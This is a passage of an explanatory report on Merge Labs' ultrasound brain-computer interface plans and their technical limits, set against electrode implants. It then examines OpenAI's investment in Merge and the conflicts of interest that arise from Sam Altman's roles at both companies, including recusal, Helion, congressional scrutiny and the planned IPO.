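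Reporter proteins would help with only part of this. A stronger echo can still be detected after more absorption, but the wavelength stays the same. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from the start-up Aleph, describes one way to get past the wavelength limit. By locating microbubbles in the blood, Aleph produced a detailed 3D image of blood vessels in a living person's brain, through the skull. But a BCI needs to follow brain activity as it happens, which a map of vessels doesn't show. On present evidence, Norman's hundred microns is realistic for the outer couple of centimeters of the brain, with coarser resolution farther down.

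### Getting past the skull

None of these figures account for the skull, which weakens and distorts ultrasound, especially at high frequencies. Merge is therefore more likely to start with a device on the dura than with a headset. WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's New Brain Tech Startup Merge Labs* reports that Merge will avoid implanted devices, but a device on the dura would fit that description only if "implanted" means placed inside the brain tissue.

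The operation to place such a device could be fairly small. Griggs and colleagues calculate that a probe like theirs would fit in a single burr hole, an opening of about 14 millimeters that neurosurgeons make routinely. Leaving the dura intact would also lower the risk of serious infections such as meningitis. But a single hole would give a view of only one area, and Norman argues that a BCI should interact with the whole brain.

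Human studies have mostly involved patients who were already missing part of their skull. Norman and Shapiro were among the scientists who imaged a man's brain in 2024 through a replacement piece of skull that lets ultrasound through. Live Science's *Scientists inserted a window in a man's skull to read his brain* describes him playing a connect-the-dots video game and strumming a guitar during the scans. Charles Liu, a neurosurgeon on the team, said the data indicated his intentions. Shapiro noted in Caltech's *window into the brain* that many patients have part of their skull removed for treatment and might benefit from such a replacement. *Mobile human brain imaging using functional ultrasound* (2025) extended this imaging to people with skull implants made of PEEK, a hard plastic.

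These studies show that functional ultrasound can pick up human brain activity once the bone is out of the way, but they do not show a person controlling a computer with it. In October 2026, Zhang's review still described all the evidence for decoding intended movements as coming from animals. Forest Neurotech has presented results showing that its ultrasound devices sense much deeper in the brain than electrodes do. Its British trial could show how well a miniature device works in patients, but it would not test Merge's proteins.

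Merge's September 2026 licensing agreement with Butterfly Network is the clearest indication of what hardware it will use. The agreement gives Merge access to Butterfly's Poseidon chips, which produce and detect ultrasound with tiny vibrating parts on silicon. Merge plans to build custom systems based on these chips. It will pay license fees up front and at milestones, pay for access to the technology, and commit to buying hardware. Butterfly also expects royalties on any products Merge sells. The announcement does not include any amounts.

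For chips of this type, Merge will use only Butterfly's, but Butterfly can license them to Merge's competitors. It did so about a month later with Bridge Neurotech, so the chips alone will give Merge no advantage over Bridge.

### What AI would add

The monkey study used a simple decoder that reduced each set of images to a few main patterns and drew straight boundaries between the directions. Griggs and colleagues suggest that neural networks could do better because they can handle the small shifts that breathing and heartbeats cause in the images. Such networks need much more training data, which researchers could collect by aligning images from many sessions.

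According to WIRED, Merge and OpenAI expect AI models to interpret what users intend, adapt to each person and handle noisy signals. They have not described a particular model or published a test of one.

Good software could get more out of a weak signal. A model trained on which words usually follow one another can turn an uncertain reading into a fluent sentence, much as autocomplete does, but it cannot recover information that the echoes never contained. The weaker the signal, the more the model has to fill in, and the harder it is to tell whether a sentence came from the user or the software.

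Shapiro also hopes to use ultrasound to change brain activity, which would let a computer send information back to the brain. Scientists are studying several ways to do this, including adding genes that make neurons sensitive to sound. Zhang says systems that both read and alter brain activity are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### Bridge Neurotech and implanted electrodes

Constantin reports that Bridge's wearable device would use functional ultrasound through the skull and AI models to decode the results. This avoids Merge's delivery problem but still relies on the slow blood signal. Bridge's first study, in Redwood City, is open to healthy adults and to people with certain skull implants, including those made of PEEK. Including both groups would let Bridge measure how much information the skull blocks, though the company has not said that this is why it did so.

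Electrodes remain far ahead in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, used a speech implant independently every day for two years. The implant was 99% accurate and let him work full time. Before that study, Griggs and colleagues cited electrodes that could decode 62 words a minute using arrays that each sample an area of about 4 by 4 millimeters.

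For speech, recording a small part of the brain quickly is enough, which weakens Merge's argument, made by Norman, that a BCI limited to one part of the brain "doesn't get you there". Wider coverage could matter more for the perception and experience Merge discusses, because those involve many regions at once. For now, electrodes are a much better option for patients who need to speak or move a cursor, so Merge's first medical product may need to offer them something else, such as safer surgery or access to deeper parts of the brain.

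## OpenAI's investment and Altman's conflict of interest

OpenAI, which Altman runs, has bought part of Merge Labs, a company he co-founded and helps govern. That makes the investment a related-party transaction, a deal between a company and a person or firm tied to its directors or executives. Such deals are legal, but the buyer may pay too much, or buy something it does not need, because one of its leaders wants the deal. How serious the conflict is depends mostly on whether Altman owns shares in Merge and who at OpenAI approved the purchase, neither of which is clear from the public record.

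### What OpenAI bought

Merge raised $252 million in its seed round, a company's first substantial sale of shares to investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* rounds this to $250 million and puts the valuation at $850 million. *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain–Computer Interfaces and Human–AI Interaction* also names Bain Capital, Interface Fund, the venture firm Fifty Years and the video game developer Gabe Newell as investors.

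OpenAI said in its announcement only that it was "participating" in the round. A person familiar with the deal told TechCrunch that OpenAI made the largest single investment, which matches OpenAI's later description of its role. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* noted that OpenAI did not disclose the amount at launch.

OpenAI's stake can be roughly estimated. It is unclear from the reports whether the $850 million valuation includes the $252 million raised. The investors together bought about 30% of Merge (252 ÷ 850) if it does, or about 23% (252 ÷ 1,102) if the new money was added to that valuation. If the five named investors were the only ones, the largest must have paid at least a fifth of the total, or about $50 million. With more investors, that minimum would be lower.

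| | $850 million includes the new money | $850 million excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge's value after the round | $850 million | $1,102 million |
| Share sold to all investors | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenAI's share if it paid $50 million | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI's share if it paid $100 million | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| OpenAI's share if it paid $200 million | 23.5% | 18.1% |

OpenAI is therefore a minority shareholder, whatever it paid. The founders, and any staff with shares, probably still own most of the company.

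### How the conflict works

As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman should want it to get as many Merge shares as possible for its money, but he is also a director of Merge and should want Merge to give up as few as possible.

Besides investing, OpenAI plans to work with Merge on "scientific foundation models" (large AI models trained on scientific data) and other tools to speed up the research. OpenAI's reputation may also make other investors more willing to join. If Merge succeeds, its device could become a new way to use ChatGPT and bring OpenAI more users.

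TechCrunch called the investment an especially "circular" deal. In such a deal, a supplier usually finances a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Merge is not known to have promised to buy anything from OpenAI, so the term fits only loosely. But each company can raise the other's value, and because Altman has a role at both, outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI is helping Merge for business reasons or because its chief executive wants Merge to do well.

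Altman's pay makes this harder to judge. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI and earned a salary of $66,000 there in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Most chief executives of large companies own a lot of their company's stock, so they lose money if it overpays for an investment. Altman's wealth is mainly in other companies. If he owned Merge shares, terms that favored Merge would make him richer at the expense of OpenAI's shareholders.

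Altman would have a conflict of interest even without shares. He can keep his Merge board seat if he leaves OpenAI, so OpenAI's money strengthens a company he could still help run afterwards. As a director of both companies, he also owes each a duty of loyalty. The two may have to negotiate what Merge pays for AI models, who may train AI on Merge users' brain recordings, and whether Merge's device must work with other companies' chatbots.

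Altman's reputation is also at stake. He has argued since 2017 that humans and AI will merge, and a working device would make him look farsighted whether or not he held shares.

Merge's other investors also have reason for concern. If one of OpenAI's competitors developed a better model for interpreting brain signals, Merge should want to use it, but Altman, one of Merge's directors, runs OpenAI. Merge has no outside director who could argue for using the competitor's model. Two of the other founders, Blania and Herbig, work mainly at a company that Altman backs.

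### Does Altman own part of Merge?

Altman probably does not own a stake in Merge Labs, at least directly. Business Today reports that he "holds no equity in the company", though it does not attribute this to a person or a document. The claim is consistent with the *Financial Times* report that Altman was not expected to invest his own money. But founders usually receive shares for starting a company and pay little or nothing for them, so he could have a stake without having invested.

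Arbiterz's *Sam Altman’s Private Investments Spark Conflict of Interest Concerns* lists Merge among the start-ups in which Altman's family office and investment vehicles have stakes, which contradicts Business Today. It gives no source, and the claim may rest only on the assumption that a founder owns shares.

In May 2026, lawyers for Musk, who was suing Altman and OpenAI, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) does not name Merge among them. This is some evidence that Altman held no stake in Merge, but it is limited. The list gave values as of 31 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced its investment in Merge, so Merge might not yet have counted as a company with an OpenAI deal.

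"No equity" may also leave out indirect interests. Altman's husband invested in the rocket maker Stoke Space through Hydrazine, the couple's family office, and the *Journal* was the first to report the connection. A founder could also have a right to receive shares later. There is no evidence that Altman has either kind of interest in Merge, but neither company has published enough to rule out both.

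If the six founders had split equally everything the investors did not buy, with nothing set aside for employees, each founder's stake would be worth about $100 million on paper. That assumes the $850 million valuation included the new money. If it did not, each stake would be worth about $142 million. Altman could benefit from a stake without selling it. He has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he uses to make more investments, and lenders generally lend more against shares with a higher valuation.

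If Altman has no shares in Merge and no right to any, the most serious accusation, that OpenAI's investment made him richer, is false. He would still have an interest in Merge's success and influence over both companies, but that is a milder problem that independent directors could manage.

### OpenAI's safeguards

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid". Some of the directors who voted to remove him felt they knew too little about his start-up investments to judge how he might gain from deals he made for OpenAI.

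Altman returned within days, and the law firm WilmerHale then reviewed what had happened, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and that he would rejoin the board. That judgment concerned his leadership and does not show that anyone had cleared each of his investments.

The new board also created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and executives, and it tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. It has never made the details public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman must disclose all his holdings, when he has to step aside, or whether the committee can block a deal.

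Altman's testimony in the Musk trial is the best public evidence of how the rules work in practice. Musk's lawyer asked Altman what he meant by saying he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, a nuclear fusion company about a third of which he owns. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, Altman answered that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

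Recusal from a decision does not cover much of what happens before it. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for the deal. He said he was recused on both sides from the agreement the companies reached in 2024 and did not sign it.

Altman was more closely involved in a $200 million data deal with Reddit, in which he then had a large stake. He helped negotiate the deal, while the board kept the right to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal" and said the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. That may be true, but a negotiator has a lot of influence over the terms a board sees.

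By the same standard, Altman could have proposed the Merge investment, argued for it and joined the negotiations, as long as others made the final decision. It is not clear whether he did any of this. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a recusal or a vote by independent directors.

Altman's conflict of interest arises because he co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity." If OpenAI had sent him as its representative, his role at Merge would have been to look after OpenAI's investment. Because he has a role of his own there, OpenAI has to rely on its board observer to do that.

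Recusal also works only if the people who decide instead are independent. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owns stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The letter does not connect Brockman to the Merge deal, but financial ties like his would make a decision by Altman's fellow executives less reassuring than one by directors without them.

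### Helion and Stoke Space

In an April 2026 investigation, the *Journal* presented Merge as part of a larger pattern. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, and several have made deals with OpenAI. The nine holdings on the court list were together worth more than $2 billion, and Forbes estimated his fortune at about $4 billion.

Helion accounts for most of that $2 billion. It was behind schedule and short of cash when Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. Altman's stake, worth about $1.7 billion at the end of 2025, would have risen to more than $10 billion on paper.

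Some OpenAI employees doubted that the technology would work. Others stayed out of an internal channel for discussing the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI decided not to invest. Helion then lowered its fundraising target to $250 million, at a valuation of $15 billion.

The episode is some evidence that OpenAI can turn down its chief executive, even when he has a lot of money at stake. It also shows the limits of recusal, because employees knew what Altman wanted even though he had no formal role in the decision, and some were reluctant to put their views in writing. OpenAI separately signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion has mentioned that contract to potential investors, which suggests that a company can benefit from a connection to OpenAI without selling it any shares.

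Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 so that Helion and OpenAI could explore future partnerships, according to a Helion spokesperson. He has kept his seat on Merge's board, even though OpenAI is already an investor in Merge and a research partner. If he has no Merge shares, he has much less to gain from Merge than from Helion, which may explain why he stayed on Merge's board. But his influence over Merge is still a conflict of interest, and leaving the board would reduce it.

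In the summer of 2025, Altman also suggested that OpenAI buy Stoke Space or take a controlling stake in it. The pitch included building data centers in space, an idea he publicly called "ridiculous" the following February. People close to OpenAI told the *Journal* that the talks were no longer active. Merge is the only one of the three companies that OpenAI is known to have invested in.

### The case for the investment

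OpenAI has a plausible business reason to invest in brain interfaces. If people eventually use AI through them, the device makers could decide which AI models are easiest to reach. Musk owns the leading BCI company and also develops AI models that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI did not mention this in its announcement, but buying into another BCI company early is a sensible precaution. Merge would also give OpenAI a demanding place to test scientific AI models.

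The outside investors strengthen the case. Bain led the round, and a lead investor usually negotiates the price that the others accept. If Bain did this, a firm risking its own money set Merge's valuation. Another investor, Seth Bannon of Fifty Years, gave his own reason for believing in the company, writing that he saw Merge as part of a long human effort to build tools that extend what people can do.

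This is the best evidence that OpenAI did not overpay, though it is not conclusive. Investors may have accepted a higher price because Altman was a founder and OpenAI was joining. The press had also been reporting the $850 million figure since August 2025, when OpenAI was expected to provide most of the money. Even a fair price would not show that OpenAI needed to invest.

The sum is small for OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to raise money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Even if OpenAI had supplied the whole $252 million, that would be about 0.02% of the valuation, and losing it would barely hurt shareholders. The sum is also far smaller than Altman's proposal for Helion.

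The conflict was also public from the start. OpenAI's announcement named Altman as a co-founder, so investors and reporters could ask about it immediately. With Stoke Space, the family's financial connection became public only after reporters investigated.

Critics can still ask why OpenAI chose Merge when it did. Merge's technology was unproven, and in March 2026, two months after the announcement, OpenAI's top product executive, Fidji Simo, was urging teams to focus on products for professional and enterprise users. OpenAI has not explained whether it compared Merge with other BCI companies, or why it needed shares rather than an ordinary research agreement. A company can reasonably make a long-term bet while cutting back elsewhere, but OpenAI's reasons should be easier to check because its chief executive co-founded Merge.

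### Congress, the states and the stock market listing

The House committee's letter of 8 May 2026 was part of an investigation into whether money from nonprofits had artificially raised the value of start-ups. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The committee's chairman, James Comer, cited Altman's Helion proposal and did not mention Merge. He asked for a briefing about the audit committee and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and set a deadline of 22 May. Those policies could show how OpenAI should have handled the Merge deal. It is unclear whether OpenAI complied.

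Comer was mainly concerned that an investment could raise the value of other companies in which an executive holds an interest. That concern fits Helion well. If "interest" means a financial interest, the concern applies to Merge only if Altman has one there.

Four days after the letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions and demands close scrutiny". The SEC declined to comment to Reuters.

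On the same day, Altman was testifying in Musk's lawsuit. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI and also owns Merge's best-known competitor, so his lawyers had strong reasons to make Altman's investments look bad. But the most useful evidence from the trial is a list of holdings and Altman's own description of his recusals, neither of which depends on the lawyers' interpretation.

On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company must file with the SEC before first selling shares on the stock market in an initial public offering (IPO). Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had not decided when to go public. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny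 of OpenAI's related-party transactions.

That scrutiny will have to wait, because a confidential filing lets the SEC review the document before the public can read it. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said the IPO had moved to 2027. By 1 December, the IPO was expected in the first half of 2027. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, the part of the filing written for investors, and must do so at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

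Even then, the prospectus might not disclose the Merge deal. SEC rules generally require companies to disclose any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. But they exempt an interest that comes only from sitting on the other company's board, owning less than 10% of it, or both. If Altman has no Merge shares, OpenAI might be able to leave the deal out, although regulators could decide that co-founding Merge gives him more than a director's interest. If the founders hold equal shares, his would be about 12% or 13% of Merge, which is too large for the exemption.
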